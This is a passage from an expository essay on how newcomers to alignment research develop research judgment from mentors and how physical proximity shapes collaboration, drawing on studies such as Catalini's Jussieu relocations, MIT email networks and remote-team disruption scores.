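The mentor is more interested in how low the score is. A probe that had learned nothing relevant to French would score about 50%. This one scored 34%, so it has probably picked up a real pattern that is reversed in the French data. The mentor asks her to read twenty answers from each set. In English, the false answers are mostly longer than the true ones, while in French they are mostly shorter. She then tries a rule that labels every long answer false and every short one true. It scores 88% in English and 36% in French, much like the probe, so the probe has probably been detecting length.

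Her own plan would have taken a week and might have appeared to succeed, because a probe trained on the French answers could have scored well by learning the opposite rule about length.

By comparing her prediction with the mentor's answer, she learns that a score well below chance suggests a reversed pattern. She also sees that she tends to collect more data before looking at the data she has, a habit that will take longer to change. If she had asked what to do next, she would have received the same advice, but it might have seemed so obvious that she would not have noticed what she had missed. Nanda also recommends repeating the mentor's reasoning in one's own words and asking what is missing, which helps to separate the reason from the instruction.

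She should also record how the mentor's suggestion turned out. If she records only the mentor's answers, she will learn to predict the mentor, but she needs the results to learn about experiments. For example, if the length rule had scored 52% in English, the mentor's guess would have been wrong, and she would have had no reason to suspect length every time a probe behaved strangely.

This could all happen over a video call, provided she realises that the French score is worth showing. If she had combined the two sets and reported one average, a mentor in another city would have seen nothing surprising, but someone who saw her screen might have noticed the French score. Collins described this mismatched salience in the sapphire case. Predicting a mentor's advice does little to fix it, because a trainee can only predict the answers to questions she thinks of asking.

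### When experience produces good intuition

The advice assumes that practice improves judgment, but in some professions it mainly makes people more confident. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when each happens. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose intuition worked well. Although they expected to disagree, they mostly agreed.

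They concluded that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning that what people observe has a stable relation to what happens next. People must also be able to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Skill can develop even when outcomes are uncertain, as it can in poker, where good bets often lose. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise argue that experience produces expertise only if the feedback is immediate and accurate, which requires a predictable task.

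Fire commanders largely meet these conditions, because they see many fires and a building usually gives some sign before it collapses. So do nurses in neonatal intensive care, some of whom could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did. At first, the nurses couldn't describe how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular cases instead of their general method, and found cues that were missing from the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then turned these cues into a training programme. A trainee in alignment could do the same by asking a mentor what looked wrong with one graph, since "how do you judge results?" is likely to get a vague answer.

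Long-term political forecasting does not meet the conditions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is an unreliable guide to whether an intuition is correct, since people who succeed by luck also become confident.

Alignment research contains work of both kinds. Debugging and small experiments meet the conditions quite well, since a fix either works or doesn't, and Perez's overnight experiments produce a lot of feedback. Interpreting results meets them in part, since a follow-up experiment can expose a mistake like the one with answer length, but only if someone thinks of running it. The regularities also change, so what a researcher learned on one generation of models may not work on the next, and expertise generally develops better when the thing people judge stays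 the same.

A counterexample can quickly show that a mathematical proposal fails, but if nobody finds one after a week of trying, the critics may just have missed it. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods. Newcomers should also find it easiest to learn from practice in those areas.

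Choosing problems is harder to learn. Some problems are surely more promising than others, so there may be patterns to learn, but seeing how three choices a year turn out gives a researcher very little practice. Learning to judge whether research would keep a much more powerful AI system safe is harder still, because no one has yet seen the outcome. Nanda reports that his intuitive recommendations have a decent success rate and that experienced researchers are often excellent, though not flawless, at choosing problems. That is plausible for predicting whether a project will produce an interesting result within a few months, since mentors see many projects finish. It is much less certain that they can also predict whether the result will matter in ten years.

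Feedback can also be quick but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback "wicked". His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who was often right about which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he infected them because he didn't wash his hands in between. A prominent alignment researcher could similarly make a prediction come true. If the researcher calls a direction promising, students and funders may move into it, and the resulting papers look like confirmation.

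Kahneman and Klein add that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Auditors, for example, may be good with figures such as accounts receivable but worse at spotting signs of fraud. A mentor who is nearly always right about why a training run failed may therefore have no special insight into which research agenda will matter, and may sound equally sure about both. It makes sense for a trainee to defer a lot on the training run and less on the agenda, even though the trainee has the least experience with judging agendas.

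### Better judgment or the mentor's preferences

A mentor's rating of an idea can be written as *r* = *q* + *p* + *e*, where *q* is the idea's true quality, *p* is the mentor's lasting preference for or against ideas of that kind, and *e* is noise, such as the mentor's mood that day. A trainee who collects hundreds of ratings from one mentor can average out the noise but not the preference, because it affects every similar idea in the same way. With more ratings, the trainee only learns that preference more precisely.

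In an experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a simple statistical model that estimated how much weight the clinician gave to each of 11 scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because they applied the same weights every time, unlike the clinicians. A trainee who learns a mentor's rules and applies them consistently might therefore outperform the mentor, even while sharing all of the mentor's systematic errors. Goldberg could measure accuracy because he knew the correct diagnoses. Nobody has comparable answers for research proposals, which also makes AI models' research judgment hard to test.

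Alignment mentors have different preferences. A commenter on the interview with Perez wrote that others should not copy how Perez picks projects. The commenter argued that people who start from what seems quick and what others are discussing will do work that somebody else would have done anyway. Someone suggested in reply that the disagreement was partly about whether alignment is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. Perez's trainees and his critic's trainees would probably learn opposite habits, and both groups could reasonably believe their judgment had improved.

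Some researchers conclude that trainees should listen less to others. Olah quotes Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, who said that most of his errors came from accepting criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began with ideas everybody dismissed. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are seldom asked to give advice. He also suspects that many PhD students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* recommends learning from people who have reached conclusions but continuing to doubt their background assumptions. That is sensible, but someone who has absorbed a preference may not recognise it as an assumption.

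One way to tell the difference is to use decisions with clear outcomes. Suppose a trainee records two forecasts before each experiment, the result she expects and the result she thinks her mentor expects. In her first 20 experiments, she is right about the mentor 10 times and about the result 11 times. In her last 20, she is right about the mentor 17 times and about the result still 11 times. She has learned to imitate the mentor, but her own forecasts of results are no better. Even if her score on results had risen to 15, that could easily be luck, because a rise of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 15 in a sample this small. A training programme could get a more precise estimate by combining the forecasts of all its trainees. Even then, someone who forecasts experiments well may still choose problems badly, because people can be expert at some tasks in their field and not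 at others.

The available checks on choices of problem are weaker. A programme could ask researchers from a different school of thought to compare a trainee's early and late proposals without knowing which is which. If only the mentor's circle prefers the late ones, the trainee has probably learned that circle's preferences. Agreement from outsiders would make real improvement more likely, although the whole field may share a mistake. Baig and colleagues found that researchers often disagree about proposals, so this would take many judges.

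Trainees can also check the reasons for their views. Olah suggests stating the strongest version of a neighbouring school's view and then saying why one agrees or disagrees. A trainee who understands why a mentor rejects a kind of project should also be able to describe a case in which the mentor would be wrong to reject it, which will be difficult for someone who has only picked up the dislike.

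Absorbing a mentor's outlook for a time may do no harm. Perez has seen people learn a great deal from researchers with strong and controversial opinions. Some people who worked with him later decided that they disagreed with his way of doing research, and he thinks this helped them form their own views. He also credits his colleagues at Anthropic with drawing him towards interesting problems. But a newcomer who sits among such colleagues is exposed to both their judgment and their preferences, and cannot easily absorb one without the other. Regular calls with a second mentor from a different school of thought would give the newcomer a basis for comparison, and in a field this small that mentor may well live in another city.

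## How proximity decides who meets and who works together

A newcomer who wants a second mentor from a different school of thought has to find one, then work with them closely enough to learn from them. Distance can hinder either step, and economists who study scientific collaboration distinguish between the two problems.

Search cost is the effort of finding a person worth working with and learning what they know. From a published paper, a reader can learn what its author did a year or two ago, but not what the author is stuck on now or whether they have time for a new project. Execution cost is the effort of meeting, coordinating and explaining once people have decided to work together.

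When two groups move into the same building, people can find each other and work together more easily, so either change could explain a rise in joint work. If the groups later move apart, joint work should fall soon afterward if the main obstacle was the effort of working together, but change little if it was finding each other, because people remember whom they have met.

The effort a project takes also affects whether people finish it. Suppose publishing an idea is worth 5 units of effort, and carrying it out takes 6 units between two cities but 4 within one building. Only neighbours will pursue it, so neighbours are likely to publish more weak papers. But when meeting is easy, people also put more work into excellent ideas, so neighbours are likely to publish more strong papers too.

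### Labs that had to move

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2017) tested these predictions on the Jussieu campus in Paris. France banned asbestos from public buildings after a 1996 report on its cancer risk, and Jussieu was full of it. From 1997 to 2014, a separate public body moved the labs in five waves while it removed the asbestos. Labs often had to leave at short notice and had little say in who their new neighbours would be.

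Before the moves, pairs of labs in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as other pairs, but the campus had put related labs near each other. During the moves, pairs in the same building were only 14% more likely to collaborate, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Catalini therefore followed the same pairs of labs over time, using 39,527 papers from 1980 to 2010. The moves brought 383 pairs into the same building and split up 248. Using difference-in-differences, he estimates that becoming neighbours made joint research 3.5 times as likely. Only 0.4% of all pairs published together in a given year, and becoming neighbours added about 1.5 percentage points to a pair's chance of doing so.

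Pairs had not begun to collaborate more before they became neighbours, so labs probably had not arranged to move next to their future partners. The rise in collaboration took two years or more to appear, so a three-month fellowship would be over long before a similar effect showed up in its fellows' publications.

Collaboration did not fall significantly after separation, and Catalini concludes that search costs matter more than execution costs in deciding who works together. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the rise, because the data are compatible with anything from no loss to quite a large one. In his model of the number of joint papers, the estimate for separation corresponds to a 36% fall, with a 95% range from a 66% fall to an 18% rise. His other models gave small, statistically insignificant rises.

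Splitting the pairs by how similar their topics were before the moves gives better support. Becoming neighbours increased collaboration between labs with different topics, which probably knew little about each other. It did little for labs with similar topics, which already read the same journals and went to the same conferences. Only these similar pairs seemed to collaborate less after separation, by about 2 percentage points a year. These differences were significant only at the 10% level, and the fall was clear only when Catalini measured similarity by keywords instead of by the references that labs cited.

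Neighbouring labs also grew more alike in their separate work. Five or more years after becoming neighbours, two labs were 20% more similar in the references they cited, even when Catalini left out their joint papers. Labs that had moved apart became less similar. This is closer to evidence of learning than a count of joint papers is, because it suggests that people picked up ideas they then used on their own. It doesn't show whether those ideas were good, since the references of two neighbouring alignment teams would also become more similar if both teams adopted the same mistaken view of which problems matter.

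When neighbours published together, their papers were 1.36 times as likely to reach the top quarter by citations, and separated pairs published fewer papers of that rank. The gains came mostly from labs working on different topics. Catalini also found more joint papers in the bottom quarter, as the theory predicts, but this increase was not significant. The worst projects never become papers, so publication data would tend to miss part of any increase.

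During the relocations, the share of the labs' on-campus collaboration that involved other labs fell by about 2 percentage points. The labs worked more with their new neighbours, but not enough to make up for working less with labs elsewhere on campus. Proximity partly redirects people's attention, so an alignment researcher who moves to a shared office may gain colleagues there but work less with collaborators in other places.

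### Ninety minutes in the same room

Catalini could not observe the conversations that led to joint work. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) arranged meetings between researchers. Harvard Medical School was offering $50,000 grants for new uses of medical imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. About 400 researchers came. The organisers assigned them at random to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people. In each room, half stood beside posters of their ideas for 45 minutes while the others walked around, and then they swapped.

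Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details, including those from other rooms and nights. So people in different rooms had much the same written information about each other as people in the same room, but they missed the conversation.

Of the pairs who shared a room, 0.28% applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of pairs who attended on the same night in different rooms. The rate was 75% higher for same-room pairs, but this difference rests on few cases. Nineteen same-room pairs applied together, and Boudreau and colleagues calculate that about eleven would have done so anyway. They give a 95% range of 4% to 112% for the increase, and the simplest comparison was significant only at the 10% level. Reviewers did not score the applications of same-room pairs higher.

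The visible difference made by an hour and a half is still surprising, because these people worked for the same university and its hospitals and could look each other up in an online directory. Having posters side by side within a room made no measurable difference, so the effect seems to have come from the chance to walk around and talk.

The effect was strongest for researchers in the same clinical area, whose chance of applying together rose from 0.35% to 0.94%. At Jussieu, however, labs with different topics gained most. The length of contact may explain why the results differ. People with a shared background can get from a poster to a project in one evening, while a mathematician and a biologist may need years of regular contact. But the studies also measured different outcomes, and a paper takes much longer than the four weeks needed for a grant application.

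Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, gave the Harvard participants electronic badges that recorded who talked to whom, then followed their publications for six years. They estimate that encounters between people with some interests in common led to 1.2 additional joint papers, and that encounters between people from the same field led to about one fewer. People from the same field also cited each other less after talking, which the researchers attribute to competition. So few pairs worked together that the direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The findings suggest that an organiser who wants lasting collaborations should introduce people whose interests partly overlap, such as an interpretability researcher and someone who builds evaluations, rather than two people training the same kind of probe.

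The experiment compared one room with another, and everybody attended in person, so it shows that a structured meeting helps people find partners, but not that they have to meet face to face. A video event with the same short exchanges might have worked as well, or much worse.

### Weak ties after offices closed

Most contacts never lead to a joint application or paper, but they can still pass on useful information. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that new information often arrives through weak ties, which are links between people who share few contacts. Close colleagues mostly know the same things, while an acquaintance in another group may know that someone has already tried a planned experiment.

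In *The Effect of Co-location on Human Communication Networks*, Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022) studied what happened to weak ties when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) stopped in-person research on 23 March 2020, using 18 months of anonymised email records for 2,834 researchers. They linked two people if they emailed each other on the same day, and called the link a weak tie if the two had no contacts in common.

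The number of weak ties on a typical weekday fell by 6.2% as soon as the campus closed, and the number of new ones fell by 38.7%. To estimate the longer-term loss, Carmody and colleagues used weekend emails to predict what weekday emails would have looked like without the closure. Few people go to their offices at weekends, so the closure should not have changed whom they ran into on those days. This method gives a loss of more than 4,800 weak ties by July 2021, or 5,110 in the main estimate. The figure seems to be a running total of weekly shortfalls, in which a tie missing for ten weeks counts ten times. Averaged over about 70 weeks, it is roughly 70 fewer weak ties on a typical weekday, out of about 900.

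The pandemic changed much more than the use of offices, and Carmody and colleagues had only three months of email from before the closure. The distance between people's offices provides a useful check. Researchers in different labs within 150 metres of each other formed fewer new weak ties after the closure, while those whose offices were further apart showed no significant change. Childcare and illness are unlikely to have affected only people with nearby offices. Within a lab, new weak ties by email increased, probably because people emailed questions they used to ask across the room.

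When MIT reopened in September 2021, many labs let people come in at most three days a week. Weak ties partly recovered, and more of the new ones than expected were between people with nearby offices. But the total number of new ties was no higher than predicted, and lower in some comparisons. Shared meals, large events and international travel were still restricted, so the shortfall may not reflect the usual effect of three days a week in the office.

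Yang and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern among about 61,000 Microsoft employees. They had a better comparison group, because some employees already worked remotely before the pandemic and the closure changed where they worked much less than it did for office workers. According to *The Future of Information Work*, which summarises the results, remote work reduced the number of ties that bridged separate groups by 9% and the share of collaboration time spent on those ties by 41%. People also had contact with 7% fewer business groups and spent a 26% smaller share of their time on contacts across groups.

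The time shares fell much more than the number of ties. Employees mostly still had someone to write to in another part of the company, but they spent less time with that person. Counting contacts would therefore understate the change. *Governing relational opportunity in hybrid work*, a 2026 review, adds that remote and hybrid employees may know who has the expertise they need but not feel confident enough to approach that person. A junior alignment researcher may similarly lack the confidence to approach a senior one in the same chat channel.

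### A step-by-step model of who emails whom

Carmody and colleagues also built a simulation to see whether losing chance meetings could by itself produce the changes at MIT. Each day the simulation creates a new email network, in which some pairs of researchers are more likely to be in touch than others.

1. Each pair gets points for the reasons its members might have to write: they emailed each other seven days ago, they have been in contact before (recent contact counts for more), they have never been in contact and might reach out, or they belong to the same research unit.
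2. The simulation checks whether the pair's offices are within 150 metres of each other. Each reason has its own proximity factor. If the offices are close, the points for that reason are multiplied by the factor, and if not, they are divided by it. A factor above 1 means that proximity strengthens the reason, and a factor below 1 means that proximity weakens it.
3. The simulation draws about 1,000 links at random, and pairs with more points have a proportionally higher chance.
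4. It adds about 500 more links in the same way, but now pairs who share a contact get extra points, as when a colleague introduces two people.
5. It stores the day's links, which affect the points for the following days.

Each reason that applies to a pair has a strength *Q* and a proximity factor *C*. In the first round, each reason adds *C* × *Q* points to the pair's total if their offices are close, and *Q* / *C* points if they are not.

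In an example with invented numbers, one link is available. Two strangers in the same research unit get 3 points for reaching out to someone new, with a proximity factor of 2, and 2 points for sharing a unit, with a factor of 1. Two old contacts in different units get 8 points, with a factor of 1.

| | Offices close | Offices far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Points for the strangers | 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 | 3 / 2 + 2 = 3.5 |
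| Points for the old contacts | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that the strangers get the link | 50% | 30% |

The number of links per day in the simulation is roughly fixed, so a researcher who meets fewer new people automatically writes more to familiar ones, even though their ties have not grown any closer. This fits the MIT records, in which the total number of connections hardly changed while people's contacts became more similar from week to week.

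Carmody and colleagues simulated the closure by treating all offices as far apart from 23 March 2020. Weak ties fell by about 65 a day in the simulation, compared with 56 in the real network. When they restored the original distances between offices, most of the lost ties returned.

The simulation shows that a loss of proximity would be enough to produce the pattern, but other causes might produce it too. Carmody and colleagues chose the settings to reproduce what they had already observed, and they allowed links only between people who had emailed each other at some point in the real data. They say the simulation is unsuitable for prediction. The simulated recovery is therefore a poor reason to expect lost ties to come back by themselves once an office reopens.

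### From citations to influence

Older studies of proximity traced knowledge spillovers through patent citations, since patents have to cite the earlier inventions they build on. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) compared each patent that cited an earlier one with a control patent of about the same date and technology class that did not cite it. The citing patents came from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the cited invention more often than the controls did, which suggested that knowledge spreads locally first.

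Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005) objected that the technology classes were too broad. Suppose one class covers all lasers, and most firms that make gas lasers are in one city. Their patents will cite each other because they make the same product, while a control patent for another kind of laser will probably come from elsewhere. The comparison would show a local spillover even if nobody in the city spoke to a competitor. When Thompson and Fox-Kean matched patents by narrower subclasses, the effect within countries largely disappeared, but the effect between countries remained. Narrow matching also discards patents that have no close match, so this result weakens the case for local spillovers but doesn't disprove it. The same problem would arise in a study of citations among alignment researchers in Berkeley, who may cite each other simply because they work on the same questions.

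Citations are also an imperfect measure of influence, since authors cite some papers only out of duty. *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) instead surveyed researchers in 15 fields about two randomly chosen references from a paper each had published in 2015. The researchers rated how much each reference had influenced their choices, from 1 (their paper would have been much the same without it) to 5 (it motivated the whole project).

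References from the citing author's own institution but a different department had the most influence. Those from the same department had less, perhaps because close colleagues already know each other's ideas. Citing authors found 64% of their references by searching a database and only 5% through a talk or class, but references they found through a talk, or whose author they knew personally, tended to influence them more.

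Sharing an institution multiplies the odds of a higher influence rating by 8.6 in the headline estimate, which applies to a reference whose text has nothing in common with the author's paper. Most references are very similar to the papers that cite them, and the model's coefficients imply a factor of about 3.5 at a similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical.

Even the smaller factor may exaggerate the effect of proximity. Duede and colleagues could ask only about papers that respondents had cited. A chemist has little reason to cite a nearby linguist unless the linguist's work mattered, so cited work from other departments may be influential partly because unimportant work from those departments goes uncited. People may also give more credit to colleagues they like. The survey supports the idea that talks and acquaintances introduce researchers to useful work outside their specialism, but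 it doesn't show how often this happens.

Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, followed 11,535 professors who changed universities in the United States between 2011 and 2020. After the move, the share of their coauthors who were new rose by about 2 percentage points, peaking around the third year. Part of the rise may predate the move, because the share was already slightly raised four years before it.

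After the professors moved, their number of publications stayed within about 5% of what Yan and Ni expected from each professor's earlier trend, even for those who moved to more prestigious universities. Citation impact did not rise, and fell slightly in later years. Professors who had been improving before they moved mostly just continued to improve, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the new university with that improvement.

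The study was not an experiment, since professors choose when and where to move. All of them had also already learned how to do research, and Yan and Ni note that institutions may matter more in the formative years. An established alignment researcher who moves to London can probably expect new collaborators and about the same output. The study provides very little evidence about newcomers who have yet to acquire research judgment.

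### Newcomers have the most to lose

If proximity matters more for starting ties than for keeping them, the harm from working remotely builds up slowly and mainly affects people who know few others. Some partly invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a researcher with 20 useful contacts loses touch with 10% of them each year and makes two new ones in an office, so the total stays at 20. Suppose also that working remotely reduces new contacts by 40%, close to the immediate fall in new weak ties at MIT, and has no effect on existing ones.

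| Useful contacts after three years | In an office | Remote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established researcher, starting with 20 | 20 | 17.8 | −11% |
| Newcomer, starting with none | 5.4 | 3.3 | −40% |

After one year, the established researcher would have lost less than one contact. If a lab tried remote work for a year and then asked its senior staff about it, they would probably say that nothing had changed. The newcomers might not complain either, because they would not know whom they would otherwise have met.

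Introductions can make it easier to find the right colleague, as chance meetings do. *Experienced teammates increase productivity in remote work*, a 2026 study of a fully remote company in Japan, found that employees produced more when their teammates had been there longer, and that recent arrivals gained the most. Working with highly productive teammates or exchanging more messages had no such effect. One possible reason is that long-serving colleagues know who knows what and can send a newcomer to the right person. Alignment fellowships do something similar by assigning each fellow a mentor, which spares the newcomer the first and hardest search.

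Alignment is also a small field whose members read many of the same papers. Two established alignment researchers may resemble the Jussieu labs with similar topics, which gained little from becoming neighbours but seemed to collaborate less once they moved apart. For these researchers, the effort of working together at a distance may matter more than the effort of finding each other. Newcomers and people from other disciplines are more likely to have trouble finding collaborators. A physicist, for example, may have useful methods but not know which alignment team could use them.

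Distance may lower the quality of a collaboration's work even when the collaboration survives. Catalini found no detectable change in how often the separated labs at Jussieu published together, but fewer of their joint papers reached the top quarter by citations. A distributed alignment team whose members already know each other could likewise keep publishing as many papers but produce fewer outstanding ones.

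## Distance, conceiving ideas and disruptive research

If separated labs like those at Jussieu produce fewer outstanding papers, one reason may be that people who rarely meet have less original ideas. Citation counts are a poor test of this because a paper can be cited often without changing the direction of its field.

*Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compares two important physics papers with similar numbers of citations. Only one started a new line of research. It introduced a model of self-organised criticality, and later papers usually cite it without citing the work it built on. The other described Bose–Einstein condensation in a gas of sodium atoms, and later papers almost always cite it together with what Bose and Einstein wrote in 1924.

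### How the disruption score works

The disruption score, *D*, turns this difference into a number. Funk and Owen-Smith developed it for patents in 2017, and Wu, Wang and Evans applied it to scientific papers two years later. It is

*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ)

where

- *n*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references;
- *n*ⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references;
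- *n*ₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The score runs from −1 to 1. Researchers call a paper disruptive if *D* is above 0 and developing if it is below 0.

Suppose five later papers cite a paper on detecting deception in language models. Three cite none of its references, and two also cite an older paper that it built on. If no other papers cite its references, *n*ₖ is 0 and *D* = (3 − 2) / 5 = 0.2. Usually many other papers do. If 95 papers cite the references but not the new paper, *D* falls to 1/100, or 0.01. If one of the first three papers had also cited the older paper, *D* would be −0.01, and the new paper would count as developing instead of disruptive.

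Most papers have a *D* close to 0. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, which puts it in the top 1%. The 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017, which is near 0 but in the bottom 6%. Only about a quarter of papers score above 0, so roughly two-thirds must lie between −0.017 and 0.

Hawley, criticizing the largest study of distance and disruption, objected that the scores are tiny and clustered in this way. In a sample of millions, chance differences such as one extra reference largely cancel out. But a small systematic difference between two groups of papers, such as longer bibliographies in one group, can move many papers across the cutoff.

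The score has some support. Wu, Wang and Evans found that Nobel Prize-winning papers rank among the most disruptive 2% on average, while review articles rank near the bottom. They also checked the score against surveys of experts. These results show that the score can identify famous breakthroughs, but they are weaker evidence that a small difference, such as that between 0.01 and −0.01, is meaningful.

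### Twenty million papers

The study Hawley criticised, *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022), appeared in *Nature* in 2023. It covers 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. A team counts as onsite if all its members give addresses in the same city, and as remote if the addresses are in two or more cities.

The share of papers with *D* above 0 fell from 28% for onsite teams to 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 km apart on average. For patents it fell from 67% to 55%. Time zones seemed to add to the effect of distance. Among papers, the share was 24% for remote teams within one time zone and 22% for those that spanned several.

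Most of this gap has other causes. Lin and colleagues estimated the difference between remote and onsite papers several times, adding more controls each time:

| What the comparison takes into account | Gap in the share of papers with *D* above 0 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8 points |
| Team size | 3.8 points |
| Also whether the paper appeared after 2000 | 2.6 points |
| Also the field | 2.6 points |
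| Also the author, by comparing papers by the same scientist | 1.5 points |
| Also career age, mix of disciplines and weak ties | 0.9 points |

Remote teams are larger, and larger teams have lower disruption scores. Remote collaboration also became more common while scores were falling across science. After accounting for both factors, controlling for the author halves the remaining gap between remote and colocated teams. This suggests that scientists who often work with distant colleagues write less disruptive papers wherever their coauthors are.

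With all the controls, the share of papers that are disruptive falls from 20.4% in onsite teams to 19.5% in teams more than 600 km apart, and the share of patents that are disruptive falls from 58.2% to 56.5%. The relative loss for papers is about 4%, compared with 21% without the controls. A lab that publishes 20 papers a year would lose about one disruptive paper every five or six years if its teams worked at that distance instead of onsite.

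Even the remaining 0.9 points may not be entirely due to distance. The study controls for time only by separating papers from before and after 2000, so it treats a paper from 1962 like one from 1999. If scores fell and distances grew within each period, some of the gap is still due to publication date.

The kind of project may also determine the kind of team. Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023) reports journalist John Timmer's comment that cause and effect are unclear, since scientists with a new idea may prefer to try it with methods they already know. A scientist might test a strange idea with the person next door, and look for a distant specialist only once the idea is established and needs a particular measurement. Comparing papers by the same author does not rule this out, because the same person does both kinds of project.

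Hawley also objected that a shared city is a poor proxy for working together onsite. Pairs counted as remote can be misclassified too, since they may have spent a whole summer in the same lab. Such errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so the effect of sharing an office could be larger than 0.9 points, though we can't tell from the study how much larger.

Lin and colleagues also used a measure that does not depend on citations, the share of papers that introduced a new scientific concept. The share was 0.40% for onsite teams and 0.32% for remote teams. This measure avoids the problems with *D*, but the comparison does not include the controls that removed most of the gap in the main result.

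It is also uncertain how well these results carry over to alignment research. The sample contains only journal articles, because conference papers may follow different citation habits. Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, and alignment researchers also post much of theirs on websites and forums. The sample also leaves out papers by anyone who listed two affiliations, which would exclude a doctoral student who lists both a university and a fellowship.

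### Who conceives the research

If distance makes it harder to develop an unfinished idea together, remote coauthors should be less involved in the early stages of a project. Many journals ask authors to state who did what, and Lin and colleagues collected 89,575 of these statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. They then looked at 21,373 scientists who had published with both onsite and remote teams.

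| The same scientist helped to | In onsite papers | In remote papers |
|---|---|---|
| Conceive the research | 63% | 51% |
| Write the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analyse the data | 58% | 50% |
| Perform the experiments | 42% | 43% |

Team size also explains a good part of this. As teams grow from two members to ten, the share of members who help conceive the research falls from 90% to 40%, while the share who perform experiments settles at about 60%. When Lin and colleagues controlled for team size, field and period, the 12-point difference in conceiving research shrank to 5.4 points. The same pairs of scientists conceived research together in 33.5% of their onsite papers and 28.3% of their remote ones, and the controls reduced this difference from 5.2 points to 2.0.

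These differences are easier to interpret than the disruption scores because they concern what people did, not how others later cited their papers. But they are self-reported, and authors may be too generous in crediting a senior colleague with conceiving a study when that colleague works nearby. Two-thirds of the statements come from one journal, *PLOS ONE*.

The most important result for newcomers is that remote coauthors were less likely to conceive research together when one was cited far more than the other. They did so 33% of the time when their citation counts were equal, but 23% of the time when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. Onsite coauthors did so about 34% of the time, however different their citation counts were. Lin and colleagues conclude that onsite teams bring new researchers into the conceptual work, while remote teams mostly give them technical tasks.

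A 10,000-fold difference in citations is extreme. The rate of conceiving research together falls by about 2 percentage points for each tenfold difference, so it would be about 4 points lower for a trainee with 10 citations and a mentor with 1,000 than for two people with equal counts. Citation counts are only a rough guide to who is junior, since a well-established researcher in a small field may have few citations.

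Lin and colleagues suggest that the onsite figure stays flat partly because many unequal pairs in the same city are students and their advisers, and advisers are supposed to develop ideas with their students. An unequal pair in different cities is more likely to be a famous scientist and someone who ran one of the analyses. An alignment fellow with an assigned mentor is probably more like the student, so the 10-point fall may exaggerate what the fellow would lose by working remotely.

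However, the finding points to a risk that remote fellows will get better at running experiments without learning why their mentors chose them. Choosing problems is the part of research judgment on which newcomers get the least feedback. A remote mentor can easily send a finished plan and ask for results, because that takes one message, while working out the plan together takes several conversations.

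### What happens when a team splits up

Chen and colleagues used the same database as Lin but followed fixed teams. They counted coauthors as the same team only if the members were exactly the same, and called a team distributed if at least one member listed a different institution from the others. About 13% of teams published together in more than one year, which let the researchers use difference-in-differences to compare a team with itself before and after a member moved.

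They call a team's work disruptive if its average *D* that year is in the top 10% of all scores. When a team became distributed, its chance of reaching that level fell by 0.6 percentage points, from about 10%. The fall seemed to grow with time and exceeded 2 points in the fourth year, although few teams last that long. VoxEU's *Disrupting science*, a summary by the same economists, reports that the chance falls by about 2 points when a team splits. That figure matches the difference between colocated teams and other teams that are distributed, or the fourth-year estimate, but not the average change within a team.

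The result held when Chen and colleagues looked only at fields such as computer science, mathematics and engineering. They also found no sign that teams that had recently produced disruptive work were more likely to split.

The penalty did not last. The estimated effect was negative and statistically significant in every period up to 2010, and slightly positive but not significant for the 2010s as a whole. After 2015 it was positive and significant, which means that teams did a little better after splitting up.

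The two studies, both co-written by Carl Benedikt Frey, contradict each other less than the University of Oxford's headlines suggest. Oxford announced the first as *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely* and the second as *Remote collaborations deliver fewer scientific breakthroughs*.

| | Lin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed team | Authors in two or more cities | Authors at two or more institutions |
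| Disruptive work | *D* above 0 | *D* in the top 10% |
| Comparison | The same scientist with different coauthors | The same coauthors before and after a change |
| Control for time | Before or after 2000 | Every year in every field |
| Average penalty | 0.9 points, from 20.4% | 0.6 points, from about 10% |
| Change over time | Smaller after 2000 for papers | Gone after 2010, then reversed |

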